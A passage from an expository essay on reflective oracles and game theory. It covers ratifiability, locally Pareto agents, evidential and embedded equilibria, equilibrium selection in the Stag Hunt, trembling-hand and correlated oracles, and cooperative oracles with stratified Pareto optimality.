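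The causal agent always makes the better choice given what the boxes contain. But the predictor responds to the agent's program, so the program helps determine what the boxes contain. A designer who writes the code before the predictor consults the oracle causes the prediction and so, by causal reasoning, should write a program that usually takes one box. Similarly, someone who writes a program that will play both sides of a Prisoner's Dilemma causes both actions, and should make it cooperate. Causal decision theory thus recommends building agents that don't follow it in these cases, even though it recommends that an agent that already exists defect and take both boxes.

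### Self-ratification

Death in Damascus is a problem for causal decision theory because the agent's choice changes its evidence about where Death is. Richard Jeffrey, who developed a leading evidential theory, had already concluded from Newcomb's problem that the option with the best expected outcome, given that one takes it, isn't always the best option. He introduced the concept of ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that has decided on it.

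*Decisions in Dynamic Settings* describes how Harper combined this idea with causal expected utility and game theory's mixed strategies to handle decisions in which choosing an option changes its expected utility. In *Mixed Strategies and Ratifiability in Causal Decision Theory*, Harper argued that mixed strategies also make causal decision theory less mysterious, because they supply objective chances that game theory needs anyway and that are easier to accept than some of the counterfactuals causal theorists had used.

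Fallenstein and colleagues take their version from James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action self-ratifies if it has the highest causal expected utility once the agent has updated its model of the world on the evidence that it takes this action. The agent first treats its action as evidence about the world, then holds the world fixed and compares what each action would cause. The table applies this test to the three cases, assuming that the copy, the predictor and Death all respond accurately.

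| Choice | What it indicates | Best action given that | Self-ratifies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with a copy | The copy cooperates | Defect, for 1 instead of ⅔ | No |
| Defect against a copy | The copy defects | Defect, for ⅓ instead of 0 | Yes |
| Take one box | The closed box is full | Take both, for $1,000 more | No |
| Take both boxes | The closed box is empty | Take both, for $1,000 instead of nothing | Yes |
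| Stay in Damascus | Death is in Damascus | Go to Aleppo | No |
| Go to Aleppo | Death is in Aleppo | Stay in Damascus | No |
| Choose a city with even odds | Death is equally likely to be in either city | Either city | Yes |

The self-ratifying choices are the ones the oracle produced. In both approaches, an agent's strategy must be a best response to a world in which others have already taken that strategy into account. Fallenstein and colleagues claim only a similarity, and describe their conditions as global constraints on the players' mixed strategies.

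Self-ratification is a test that an agent applies to its own choice while it deliberates, but the program of an agent with a reflective oracle contains no such test, and the agent never updates on its own action. It needs only an ordinary causal comparison, because the oracle answers the other programs correctly and they therefore respond correctly to its strategy. Self-ratification is also more general, because it can handle a predictor who is right nine times out of ten, whereas a reflective oracle's answers are always correct.

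The even mixture passes the test only weakly, because if Death is equally likely to be in either city, always going to Aleppo would give the agent the same chance of survival. Gibbard (1992) calls such a strategy "uniquely but weakly self-ratifying", since it is the only strategy that is optimal when the agent expects to follow it, but the others are then equally good. He found this strange and left the puzzle unresolved. Learning which city the oracle has picked doesn't give the agent a reason to change its choice, because Death's call to the oracle is independent of the agent's.

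### Agents that look for joint improvements

Stuart Armstrong used the reflective oracle with a different kind of agent. His locally Pareto agent looks for small changes that would benefit both players. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative makes one player better off without making another worse off.

In a two-player game, the agent works as follows:

1. It makes repeated oracle queries to estimate the probability of each of its own actions and each of the other player's, to within a small margin δ.
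2. It looks for a pair of actions, one for each player, such that making both slightly more likely would benefit both players. The benefit has to be certain despite the margin of error.
3. If it finds no such pair, it chooses an action at random, using its estimate of its own probabilities. If it does find one, it follows those probabilities with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise plays its own action from the pair. Here ε is much larger than δ.

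The agent seems to ask what it will do and then do it, but step 3 rules out most answers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 1's expected utility is ⅓ + ⅔s_2 − ⅓s_1, where s_1 and s_2 are the players' probabilities of cooperating, and player 2's is the same with s_1 and s_2 swapped. If both probabilities rise by the same small amount, each player's expected utility rises by a third of that amount.

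Suppose the oracle's answers implied that two such agents each cooperate with probability 0.4, and let ε be 0.01 and δ be 0.0001. Both agents would see a joint improvement, so each would cooperate with probability 0.99 × 0.4 + 0.01 = 0.406. The oracle's answers would then be wrong by much more than the margin. The answers can be consistent only if no joint improvement is left, apart from small errors, so at least one of the agents must cooperate almost all the time.

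The agents therefore avoid mutual defection, but they may not share the gains fairly. Both might always cooperate and get ⅔ each, but it is also Pareto optimal for one to always cooperate while the other always defects, which gives the cooperator nothing. A program that always defects can exploit a locally Pareto agent this way. As long as more cooperation by both would help both, the agent cooperates more often, until it cooperates almost always. Against a program that always cooperates, the agent may do anything, since every mixture of cooperation and defection gives a Pareto-optimal outcome.

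Armstrong's repair adds a check before step 2. If the estimates show that the agent's expected utility is certainly below what it can guarantee itself, it plays the strategy that guarantees that amount. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that strategy is defecting, which guarantees ⅓. Against a program that always defects, the repaired agent cooperates with a probability of only about δ. When two repaired agents meet, the outcome is approximately Pareto optimal and gives each at least about ⅓. For example, if one of them always cooperates, the other has to cooperate at least about half the time.

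Demanding more than ⅓ is risky, because if an agent defects whenever it expects less than some higher amount, mutual defection becomes a consistent outcome between two such agents. Armstrong's better solution is to give each agent a set of acceptable outcomes, so two agents can cooperate if their sets overlap. Agents that demand too much still end up defecting. For example, two agents that each insist on 0.7 can't agree, because no outcome gives both players 0.7.

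Agents that look only for small improvements can also get stuck. In the Stag Hunt, each of two hunters gets 1 if both hunt a stag, ¾ from hunting a hare, and 0 from hunting a stag alone. If both are hunting hares, slightly raising their probabilities of hunting the stag makes both worse off. Small increases can benefit both only once these probabilities add up to more than ¾, so locally Pareto agents can keep hunting hares. Armstrong suggests an agent that raises its own probability whenever it is below ⅜. Two of these would end up hunting the stag. To get an unmodified locally Pareto agent to do the same, it would have to be prepared to raise its probability as far as ¾. It could then get as little as ¼ × ¾ = 3/16 against an opponent that always hunts hares.

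A causal agent only needs a model of what its own action causes. Locally Pareto agents cooperate where causal agents can't, but they also have to know which part of the world is the other player and what that player wants.

### An attempt at evidential equilibrium

In May 2015, Jessica Taylor and five others met at Stanford to explore what other kinds of equilibrium reflective oracles might produce. Their *MIRIx Stanford report* defines an evidential equilibrium using a probability distribution over combinations of actions. Each player values an action by its expected utility given that they take it, which includes what the action indicates about the other players. This expected utility is undefined for an action with probability 0, so the definition uses distributions that give such actions a small probability and takes the limit as that probability goes to 0.

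Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets this definition. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Given that one player cooperates, the other does too and each gets ⅔, whereas given that one defects, both do and each gets ⅓, so cooperation remains better as ε shrinks.

A commenter pointed out that the definition was much too permissive. Because the small probabilities can be assigned to any combination of actions, a player can stick with an action if, for every alternative, some choice by the other player would make that alternative no better. For example, suppose action A always gives player 1 a payoff of 0.5, while action B gives 0.9 if player 2 goes left and 0.4 if player 2 goes right. Player 2 always gets 1 for going left and 0 for going right. Suppose also that A and left occur together with probability 1 − ε, and B and right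 with probability ε. Player 1 then expects only 0.4 from B, because choosing B would be a sign that player 2 had gone right, against their own interests. So player 1 chooses A and gives up the 0.9 that B would have given with player 2 going left.

According to the reply in the comments, the definition was probably wrong. The reply gives a new one, under which a distribution is an equilibrium if every combination of actions has positive probability and every player maximises evidential expected utility, or if it is a limit of such distributions. This definition seemed wrong too, according to a later edit. One problem is that player 2 in the example can never maximise utility by going right, so no distribution that gives going right a positive probability can qualify. The game therefore has no evidential equilibrium under the new definition.

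The Stanford group also considered oracles with correlated answers, such as the identical answers in Matching Pennies that made player 2 lose every round. If the agents keep their causal counterfactuals, each accounts for correlations among the other players' actions but ignores any correlation between those actions and its own. The report calls the result a joint Nash equilibrium. The group suspected that other counterfactuals would lead to other kinds of equilibrium, but ran out of time before working out how to construct them.

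Every Nash equilibrium was an evidential equilibrium under the original definition, because the players' actions are independent. For the same reason, changing an agent's decision theory may not be enough to make it cooperate. If an agent knows all the probabilities in the oracle's answers, its own action gives it no further evidence about its copy's action. The action can be evidence about the copy only if the agent is still uncertain about something that affects both of them, such as which program each is running.

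### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, build agents with this kind of uncertainty. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own program, so the agent predicts its own actions as well as everything else. When it considers an action, it infers which universes would make that action likely. Within each universe the players still choose independently, so their actions are connected only in the agent's beliefs.

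Meulemans and colleagues define two main kinds of equilibrium, along with correlated versions for players who see different things. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including beliefs about what its actions indicate. Those beliefs correctly predict what happens, but they can be wrong about actions the agent never takes. In an embedded equilibrium, beliefs about untaken actions come from a given distribution that represents real similarities between the players. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium for a suitable distribution, and every embedded equilibrium is a subjective one. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be both, although it is not a Nash equilibrium.

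The main convergence theorem concerns games that the same agents repeat forever while seeing one another's actions. If the agents' beliefs don't rule out what actually happens, and always give every action a positive probability, the agents eventually come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they also share the same beliefs, their behaviour comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium, but neither result guarantees that they cooperate.

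In one example, whether two identical agents cooperate depends on how likely each thinks it is that the other is an exact copy. They repeatedly play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, multiplied by three, and care only about the current round. Each starts with probability α that the other is a copy and probability 1 − α that it is an independent draw from a set of possible policies. Let c be the current probability of a copy. If the other is a copy, cooperating brings 2 instead of 1, a gain of 1. If it is independent, cooperating lowers the payoff by 1 whatever the other does. The expected gain from cooperating is therefore c − (1 − c) = 2c − 1, so the agents cooperate when c is above ½.

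If α is above ½, the agents cooperate from the first round. Otherwise they begin by defecting, but every round in which they act alike raises the probability they assign to being copies. Let m be the initial probability that a policy drawn from the set would defect in every round so far, given that its opponent did too. Then this probability is c = α/(α + (1 − α)m), and the agents start to cooperate once α exceeds m/(1 + m) and continue forever.

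Whether the agents reach this point depends on how many of the possible policies would defect forever. Suppose m falls towards 0.2 but never below it. With α = 0.3, the agents switch to cooperation once m drops below about 0.43. With α = 0.1, they would switch only if m fell below about 0.11, so they defect forever. Their behavior in this case also approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that α should be large because a universe with two identical agents has a much shorter description than one with two different agents. This is reasonable if the agents might be copies, but the argument is about which beliefs to start with, and the convergence theorem doesn't settle that. Their full theory also replaces the reflective oracle with a related device, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants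 use it too.

The new equilibria are related to Spohn's dependency equilibria. *Dependency Equilibria* argues that mutual cooperation can be fully rational even in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Both approaches also face the objection that defeated the Stanford group's first definition. In the game with actions A and B, player 1 could believe that choosing B would mean that player 2 goes right. Player 1 would then never choose B, so nothing would contradict this belief, and giving up 0.9 would be part of a subjective embedded equilibrium. An embedded equilibrium excludes this only if the distribution that describes the players' similarities is realistic.

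Causal agents can also cooperate if they start with enough probability on the false hypothesis that their environment copies their actions. Meulemans and colleagues describe two such agents that come to cooperate, each believing that its own cooperation causes the other's. Their mistaken theory of the environment is the counterfactual F(a, a) again. The self-predicting agents reach the same outcome without this mistake, since they treat their cooperation only as evidence that the other agent will cooperate.

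## Which equilibrium is played

Causal agents that share a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, but many games have several. In the Stag Hunt, both players agree on which equilibrium is best but can still end up in a worse one. The payoffs here are four times those in the earlier Stag Hunt.

| | Hunter 2 hunts stag | Hunter 2 hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
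| **Hunter 1 hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

### Three consistent answers

Let action 1 be hunting the stag, and let s be the probability that the other hunter does so. Once we divide the payoffs by 4, the stag is worth s and the hare ¾, so

P(E_i = 1) = (s − ¾ + 1)/2 = (s + ¼)/2.

This is above ½ when s is above ¾, and below ½ when s is below ¾. If hunter 2 hunts the stag with probability above ¾, the oracle must make hunter 1 hunt the stag with certainty, and then hunter 2 as well. If hunter 2's probability is below ¾, both must hunt hares. If it is exactly ¾, the oracle is answering hunter 2 at random. It may do this only if hunter 2's two actions have equal expected payoffs, so hunter 1's probability must also be ¾.

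| Equilibrium | Probability that O answers 1 to each query | P(E_i = 1) | Average payoff to each hunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hunt hares | 0 | ⅛ | 3 |
| Both hunt the stag | 1 | ⅝ | 4 |
| Mixed | ¾ | ½ | 3 |

The mixed equilibrium pays no more than hunting hares, and three times in eight one hunter comes home with nothing.

As in Battle of the Sexes, all three sets of answers are correct, so the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. Both hunters prefer 4 to 3, but that doesn't determine it either, because each hunter compares only its own two actions while the other's odds stay fixed.

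### Leaving the choice to the oracle

A reader commenting on Fallenstein's first post on the idea, in 2014, asked whether different consistent versions of the oracle correspond to different methods of equilibrium selection, and whether bargaining problems get "outsourced" to the oracle. Fallenstein agreed that the choice of equilibrium is outsourced to the oracle, but wouldn't quite call each version a method of selection.

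One reason is that many oracles correspond to the same equilibrium. An oracle that leads both hunters to hunt the stag also answers questions about unrelated machines, and some of those answers can vary. An example is the answer about a machine that asks the oracle about itself at the threshold ½ and returns the reply. Each variation gives a different reflective oracle, but the hunters behave the same way. Fallenstein also pointed out that if two selection methods pick the same equilibrium, the oracle's answers don't show which method was used.

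Still, a single reflective oracle determines the outcome of every finite game with rational payoffs, once the game and its players are written as programs. The outcomes need not follow any principle. Under the same oracle, hunters could pursue the stag when a hare is worth 3 and pursue hares when a hare is worth only 1.

Explaining which equilibrium is played is harder in classical game theory. In a passage quoted in van Damme's *Strategic Equilibrium* (2002), Nash argued for his concept on the grounds that a rational prediction should be unique, that the players should be able to use it, and that knowing it should not lead them to act against it. Only an equilibrium meets the last condition, but if a game has three equilibria, the argument works only if the theory also picks one. Agents with a reflective oracle don't need such a theory, because any particular oracle already gives them one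 consistent prediction. However, they must all use the same oracle, which is itself a strong assumption.

### The same game in different code

An oracle can treat two copies of one game differently. Suppose a programmer writes a second version of the Stag Hunt in which F first adds 2 and 2 and discards the result. The payoffs are unchanged, but the comparison machines E_1′ and E_2′ have different code from E_1 and E_2, so queries about them are different too.

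An oracle can answer 1 about E_1 and E_2 and 0 about E_1′ and E_2′. All four answers are correct because E_1 and E_2 call the oracle only about each other, as do E_1′ and E_2′. Theorem 2.1(ii) then lets us make the oracle reflective on every other query without changing these four answers. With the resulting oracle, agents hunt the stag in the first version of the game and hares in the second. Ten versions would allow 3^10 = 59,049 combinations of equilibria.

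The difference in code can't cause a mismatch within a single hunt. Each comparison machine runs the program of the hunter who is actually there, so under a reflective oracle, one hunter never goes after the stag with certainty while the other goes after a hare.

### Agents that make the same query

The opposite case is a symmetric game in which both agents ask the oracle the same question. This happens if one program A takes both roles and its comparison machine E runs F(1, A()) and F(0, A()). The oracle answers 1 to (E, ½) with a single probability, so both agents must use the same odds. This rules out none of the Stag Hunt's three equilibria, since both hunters have the same odds in each.

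Whether agents make the same query matters in games that reward players for acting differently. Suppose two people each get 1 if they choose different doors and 0 if they choose the same one. The game has two equilibria in fixed actions, one for each way of assigning the doors, and a mixed equilibrium in which each player chooses either door with even odds. If the agents make the same query and choose door 1 with probability s, door 1 is worth 1 − s and door 0 is worth s, so E returns 1 with probability 1 − s. E therefore behaves like the liar machine, and s must be ½. The agents choose the same door half the time and get ½ each on average, although either of the other two equilibria would give them both 1.

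Unequal doors make the outcome worse. Suppose that when the agents choose differently, the one at door 1 gets 1 and the one at door 0 gets ½. If each agent picks door 1 with probability s, then door 1 is worth 1 − s and door 0 is worth ½s. The two are equal in equilibrium, so s is ⅔. Each agent then gets only ⅓ on average, less than the ½ that the agent at door 0 gets when they choose differently.

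If each agent's program has a different number attached, as in the general construction for n players, the two queries differ, and the oracle can answer 1 to one and 0 to the other. The numbers don't affect the payoffs.

Since the players make identical queries and some oracle is reflective on (E, ½), every symmetric game with two actions and rational payoffs has an equilibrium in which all the players use the same strategy.

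### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists have tried to find principles for choosing among equilibria. The best-known attempt is the 1988 theory of Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, which uses two criteria. The first is payoff dominance, which holds when one equilibrium gives every player more than another does. In the Stag Hunt, the equilibrium where both players hunt the stag payoff-dominates the one where both hunt hares, because each player gets 4 instead of 3.

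Risk dominance concerns how safe an equilibrium is for players who are unsure what the others will do. With two players and two actions, we multiply the losses each player would suffer by deviating alone from an equilibrium, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. A hunter who abandons a joint stag hunt loses 1, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. A hunter who goes after the stag while the other hunts hares loses 3, so the product is 3 × 3 = 9, and hunting hares is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant action is also the one with the higher expected payoff if the other player is equally likely to take either action. Here that payoff is 2 for the stag and 3 for the hare.

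Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, describe the reasoning Harsanyi and Selten had in mind. An outside observer supposes that each hunter assigns some probability to the other hunting hares, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Hunting the stag is better only if that probability is below ¼, so the observer expects each hunter to hunt the stag with probability ¼. Hunters who share this expectation value the stag at ¼ × 4 = 1 and the hare at 3, so both choose the hare. Since that is already an equilibrium, their expectations settle there.

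The two criteria disagree about our game. Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance first, although they knew its justification was questionable, so their full theory selects the stag. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, Harsanyi (1995) replaced that theory with one that gives payoff dominance no priority and uses the strength of the players' incentives to estimate how likely each equilibrium is to emerge.

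The argument for hunting the stag is that the hunters know they would agree on it if they could talk, so they should be able to choose it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the group is rational, when the task is to explain what each individual does. They also describe a bet in which you win $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both accepting is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but you would need to be more than 90% sure that the stranger will accept before you could expect to gain by accepting. In experiments on games like this, people often fail to reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

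### Uncertainty about the hare

Van Damme and Carlsson prefer to derive the players' doubts from the game itself. Suppose the value of a hare varies widely, with all values equally likely, and each hunter observes it with a small independent error. A hunter who observes a value above 4 takes the hare whatever the other does, and one who observes a value below 0 hunts the stag.

Suppose we have shown that both hunters choose the hare at every observation above 3.5. A hunter who observes 3.5 thinks the other's observation is equally likely to be higher or lower. The other will therefore join a stag hunt at most half the time, so the stag is worth at most 2 and the hare is better. The same is true slightly below 3.5, so we can lower the bound and repeat the argument until the bound reaches 2. Starting from the other end, we can show that both hunters choose the stag at every observation below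 2. A hunter who observes 3 therefore hunts the hare, the risk-dominant choice, however small the errors are.

The result depends on the kind of uncertainty. In another version, a hare is normally worth 3, but each hunter independently has a small chance ε of meeting one worth more than 4. Hunting the stag after meeting an ordinary hare is still an equilibrium if 4(1 − ε) is at least 3, that is, if ε is at most ¼. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the right kind of uncertainty depends on the situation being modelled.

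The criteria can also disagree when there are more players. Suppose three hunters must all take part to catch the stag. Risk dominance selects the stag if a hare is worth less than about 0.38 of a hunter's share, whereas the argument from small errors selects the stag only if a hare is worth less than ⅓ of a share. If a hare is worth 0.35 of a share, risk dominance selects the stag and the argument from small errors selects the hare.

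A reflective oracle can satisfy any of these criteria but doesn't have to. We could add one as a further condition on the oracle's answers. Cooperative oracles, for example, have to give the players a Pareto-optimal outcome. Alternatively, we could write the uncertainty about the hare into the world program and give each agent its observation as an input. Every reflective oracle would then have to choose the hare when the observed value is 3, provided the possible observations are spaced finely enough.

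### Trembling hands

Another approach, Selten's trembling-hand perfection, excludes equilibria that depend on nobody ever making a mistake. We give each player a small chance of taking any action by mistake and find the equilibria of this altered game. An equilibrium of the original game is perfect if it is a limit of these equilibria as the chance of a mistake goes to zero. The *MIRIx Stanford report* proposes the same test for oracles. We add a little noise to the oracle calls and find an oracle that is reflective for the noisy programs. A trembling-hand reflective oracle is a limit of such oracles as the noise goes to zero.

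The ultimatum game, which the reader mentioned to Fallenstein in 2014, shows what this can do. Suppose a proposer either splits $10 evenly or asks for $8, and a responder decides in advance whether to accept the uneven split. If the responder refuses it, neither gets anything. Let action 1 be asking for $8 for the proposer and accepting for the responder, and let g and t be the probabilities that they choose these actions. Dividing the dollars by 10 gives

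P(E_1 = 1) = ¼ + ⅖t and P(E_2 = 1) = ½ + g/10.

One solution is g = t = 1, where the proposer asks for $8 and the responder accepts. But if g is 0, the responder's two actions have the same expected payoff, so the oracle may give any value of t. As long as t is at most ⅝, the proposer has no reason to ask for more than half. The even split is therefore also an equilibrium. It depends on the responder's threat to refuse $2, which the responder never has to carry out.

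Suppose noise reverses each oracle reply with probability 0.01. The proposer then asks for $8 at least 1% of the time, so E_2 returns 1 with probability at least 0.501, and the oracle's reply to the responder must be to accept. The responder then accepts 99% of the time, so the proposer does best to ask for $8. Any small amount of noise rules out the even split, so it isn't a limit of the noisy solutions.

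The same noise eliminates no equilibria in the Stag Hunt. Whether both hunters intend to hunt hares or both intend to hunt the stag, a 1% chance that the other does the opposite is too small to change either's mind. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that any player who deviates alone does worse, and van Damme and Carlsson note that strict equilibria survive all the established refinements. The mixed equilibrium also survives, because the oracle only has to raise its probability from 0.75 to about 0.755 to compensate for the noise.

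Taylor later used a related idea for evidential agents. An evidential agent choosing between $5 and $10 might be certain that it will take the $5. Its expectation for the $10 is then undefined, and a bad estimate could keep it from ever taking the $10. *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles* avoids this with an oracle that answers questions about conditional probabilities. The oracle is a limit of cases in which every possible set of answers has positive probability. In all those cases, the agent estimates the value of both bills correctly, so it takes the $10.

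Taylor then found a problem with sequential decisions. A first agent either ends the game with utility 0 or passes control to a second, which chooses between ½ and 1. In one solution, the first passes control and the second chooses ½, because in the cases leading up to the limit, the first is more likely to choose 0 when the second chooses 1. The first agent's choice of 0 has probability 0 in the limit, but this pointless threat still determines the result. The threat depends on the agents' mistakes being correlated. A causal agent in the second position, whose world contains independent mistakes, would hold the first agent's probabilities fixed and choose 1.

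### Why averaging two oracles can fail

Averaging reflective oracles isn't a reliable way to compromise between them, because the average may not be reflective. Suppose one reflective oracle answers 0 about both hunters and another answers 1. Their average answers 1 to each query with probability ½. Then s is ½, so E_i returns 1 with probability (½ + ¼)/2 = ⅜. Given that probability, a reflective oracle would have to answer 0 with certainty, so the average isn't reflective.

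The hunters would also do badly with it. Because the calls are independent, they would choose different animals half the time and average 2.5 each, less than in any of the three equilibria.

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. The set of reflective oracles is not convex, so a small change in a game can force a jump in behaviour. Suppose the value of a hare, h, rises from below 0 to above 4. When h is below 0, the only equilibrium is for both players to hunt the stag, and when h is above 4, it is for both to hunt hares. In between, s can be 0, 1 or h/4. No choice among these values takes s continuously from 1 to 0 as h rises, so any rule for selecting an equilibrium must jump somewhere. Payoff dominance jumps when h is 4, and risk dominance when h is 2.

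### A correlated oracle

Taylor devised a version of the oracle that avoids this problem by giving up independent calls. It covers a finite set of machines. The oracle draws a single list of answers, one for each machine, from a probability distribution D over the possible lists, and every agent takes its answer from that list.

Each machine outputs a query that assigns a score to every possible answer, and the scores may depend on the rest of the list. In a game, an agent's query scores each action by the payoff it would bring if the other agents followed the list. Write O(M) for the listed answer to machine M and q_k(O) for the score of answer k. D is reflective if, for every machine M and every answer a that M may receive,

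E_D[q_a(O) | O(M) = a] ≥ E_D[q_k(O) | O(M) = a] for every alternative k.

So each answer must be the best one given what receiving it reveals about the others. The Stanford group left out this conditioning in 2015, so their correlated oracle allowed the players in Matching Pennies to always match. That solution fails under Taylor's definition because player 2 would do better by playing the opposite of each answer.

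Applied to games, the condition describes exactly the correlated equilibria. Huang, Kline and Man (2025) explain these in the usual way in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*. A mediator draws a combination of actions and privately recommends to each player their own action, and no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

In the Stag Hunt, let p_SS be the probability that the list sends both hunters after the stag, p_SH the probability that it sends hunter 1 after the stag and hunter 2 after a hare, and so on. A hunter 1 who receives "stag" should obey if 4p_SS ≥ 3(p_SS + p_SH), and one who receives "hare" should obey if 3(p_HS + p_HH) ≥ 4p_HS. With the matching conditions for hunter 2, this gives

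p_SS ≥ 3p_SH, p_SS ≥ 3p_HS, 3p_HH ≥ p_HS and 3p_HH ≥ p_SH.

Because these inequalities are linear in the probabilities, any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution, so the set of solutions is convex. Taylor's general proof uses the same fact in another form. If an answer is best under each of two distributions, conditional on receiving it, then it is also best under any mixture of them.

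The compromise that failed before now works, because the list can send both hunters after the stag half the time and both after hares the other half. Each hunter's answer reveals what the other will do, so both should follow their answers, and each gets 3.5 on average. The hunters' behaviour can also change gradually as h rises, instead of having to jump. For any h between 0 and 4, the list can send both after hares with probability h/4 and otherwise both after the stag.

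Correlated equilibria are also easier to compute. A game with rational payoffs always has a correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities, and known algorithms find approximate correlated equilibria in polynomial time. Taylor conjectured that approximate solutions for the correlated oracle on a finite set of queries can also be found in polynomial time.

Despite these advantages, the agents no longer have to play a Nash equilibrium, so the central theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues no longer holds for them. Each agent must also see only its own answer, because otherwise a player in Matching Pennies could look up the opponent's. To avoid paradoxes, Taylor also forbids a machine's query from depending on the odds of its own answer. This excludes the liar machine, which an ordinary reflective oracle handles by answering with even odds. It also excludes two players who make the same query,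 since each one's payoffs would depend on the answer to its own query.

The correlated oracle does not help to select an equilibrium either. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so there are more solutions to choose from. Huang and colleagues narrow them down by requiring the recommendations to remain optimal when the mediator makes small mistakes. This condition excludes weakly dominated actions, which never do better than some alternative and sometimes do worse, but the remaining solutions need not form a convex set. The condition excludes no correlated equilibrium of the Stag Hunt. The game's mixed equilibrium gives every combination of actions a positive probability, so it satisfies the condition. By their main theorem, every other correlated equilibrium of the game then satisfies it too, including the one in which both hunters always hunt hares.

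## Choosing an oracle that gives the players a Pareto-optimal outcome

A cooperative oracle is an ordinary reflective oracle with independent calls, chosen from all the reflective oracles so that the players of each game get an outcome that is Pareto optimal for them. Taylor's correlated oracle, by contrast, enlarges the set of consistent outcomes. Garrabrant (2017) introduced the cooperative oracle in *Cooperative Oracles*, having developed the idea with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. He stopped the series of posts before the one that was to define the oracle, because a co-author planned a formal paper. He later referred a reader to an author who posts as Diffractor, whose write-up appeared in 2018.

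### Agents that match each other

Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates exactly as often as the other does. A program can do this by running the threshold-halving procedure, described earlier as a way to handle machines that may not halt, on its opponent's program. It then returns 1 with the same probability as the opponent.

When two such agents meet, any common probability s of cooperating, from 0 to 1, is consistent. For example, if the oracle's answers imply that both cooperate 40% of the time, then they do. With the payoffs used earlier, each gets ⅓ + ⅓s, so both do best when s is 1, but the definition of a reflective oracle also allows every lower value. Garrabrant wants to choose an oracle for which s is 1.

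We could change the agents instead. *Pavlov Generalizes* (Demski, 2019) describes a program called NicerBot, which cooperates slightly more often than it predicts its opponent will. Two NicerBots can't both cooperate 40% of the time, because each would have to cooperate slightly more often than the other, so they must always cooperate. The drawback is that NicerBot also cooperates occasionally with an opponent that always defects.

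The project began as an attempt to improve on NicerBot, according to a comment under *Cooperative Oracles: Nonexploited Bargaining* (2017), the next post in the series. The goal was an agent that cooperates with itself under every reflective oracle and is never exploited, even slightly. No agent that responds only to its opponent's probability can do both. To avoid all exploitation, it must always defect against an opponent that always defects. If two copies both defect, each is therefore responding correctly to the other, so mutual defection is consistent under some reflective oracle. Matching agents are never exploited, but they cooperate with each other only under the right oracle.

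### Why ordinary Pareto optimality selects nothing

Requiring a reflective oracle to be Pareto optimal for all programs doesn't narrow the choice of oracle. Garrabrant attaches a utility function to each program, perhaps in a comment in its code. All programs share one oracle, and for every program there is another with the opposite utility function. Any change to the oracle that helps one program therefore hurts another, which makes every oracle Pareto optimal.

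Diffractor illustrates this with a jailer who takes no action but wants the two prisoners to spend as long as possible in jail. The jailer's utility is 1 minus the average of the prisoners' utilities, or ⅔ − ⅓s.

| Probability that each prisoner cooperates | Each prisoner's expected utility | Jailer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ⅓ | ⅔ |
| ½ | ½ | ½ |
| 1 | ⅔ | ⅓ |

Each step down the table is better for the prisoners and worse for the jailer, so all three outcomes are Pareto optimal if the jailer's preferences count along with the prisoners'. Pareto optimality then no longer singles out mutual cooperation, even though the jailer isn't a player in the game.

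### Leaving out the spectators

To exclude the jailer, we need a way to tell who is playing. Garrabrant and his co-authors do this using the oracle queries in the code. One player depends on another if the first player's program, or the program that computes the first player's utility, may query the oracle about the second. Dependence is transitive, and every player depends on itself. The jailer depends on both prisoners because his utility is calculated from their actions. The prisoners depend on each other but not on him.

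*Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima* (2017) uses this relation to define a weaker kind of improvement. A change from one consistent outcome to another is a stratified Pareto improvement for a player P if:

- P is better off;
- nobody that P depends on is worse off;
- everybody who does not depend on P acts as before.

An outcome is stratified Pareto optimal if no player has such an improvement available.

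Suppose both prisoners switch from cooperating half the time to full cooperation. Prisoner 1 gains, and so does prisoner 2, the only other player that prisoner 1 depends on. The jailer loses, but he depends on prisoner 1, so neither of the conditions on other players applies to him, and the change is a stratified improvement for prisoner 1. The jailer can't reverse it, because the prisoners don't depend on him and an improvement for him would have to leave their actions unchanged. Only full cooperation is stratified Pareto optimal.

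The change to full cooperation is a stratified Pareto improvement but not an ordinary one, because it makes the jailer worse off. A commenter on Diffractor's write-up objected that the stratified definition is stricter than the ordinary one, since everyone seems to be either no worse off or unaffected. That would be true if every other player were someone P depends on or someone who doesn't depend on P. But when P is prisoner 1, the jailer fits neither description, because he depends on prisoner 1 and prisoner 1 doesn't depend on him.

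Without the condition on players who don't depend on P, a change of oracle that helped two hunters in a Stag Hunt could count as an improvement even if it harmed players in an unrelated game. Diffractor's version of the condition holds fixed the utilities of players who don't depend on P, instead of their actions. This lets a spectator's preference break the tie when two outcomes are equally good for all the players.

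### Existence, and a chain with no beginning

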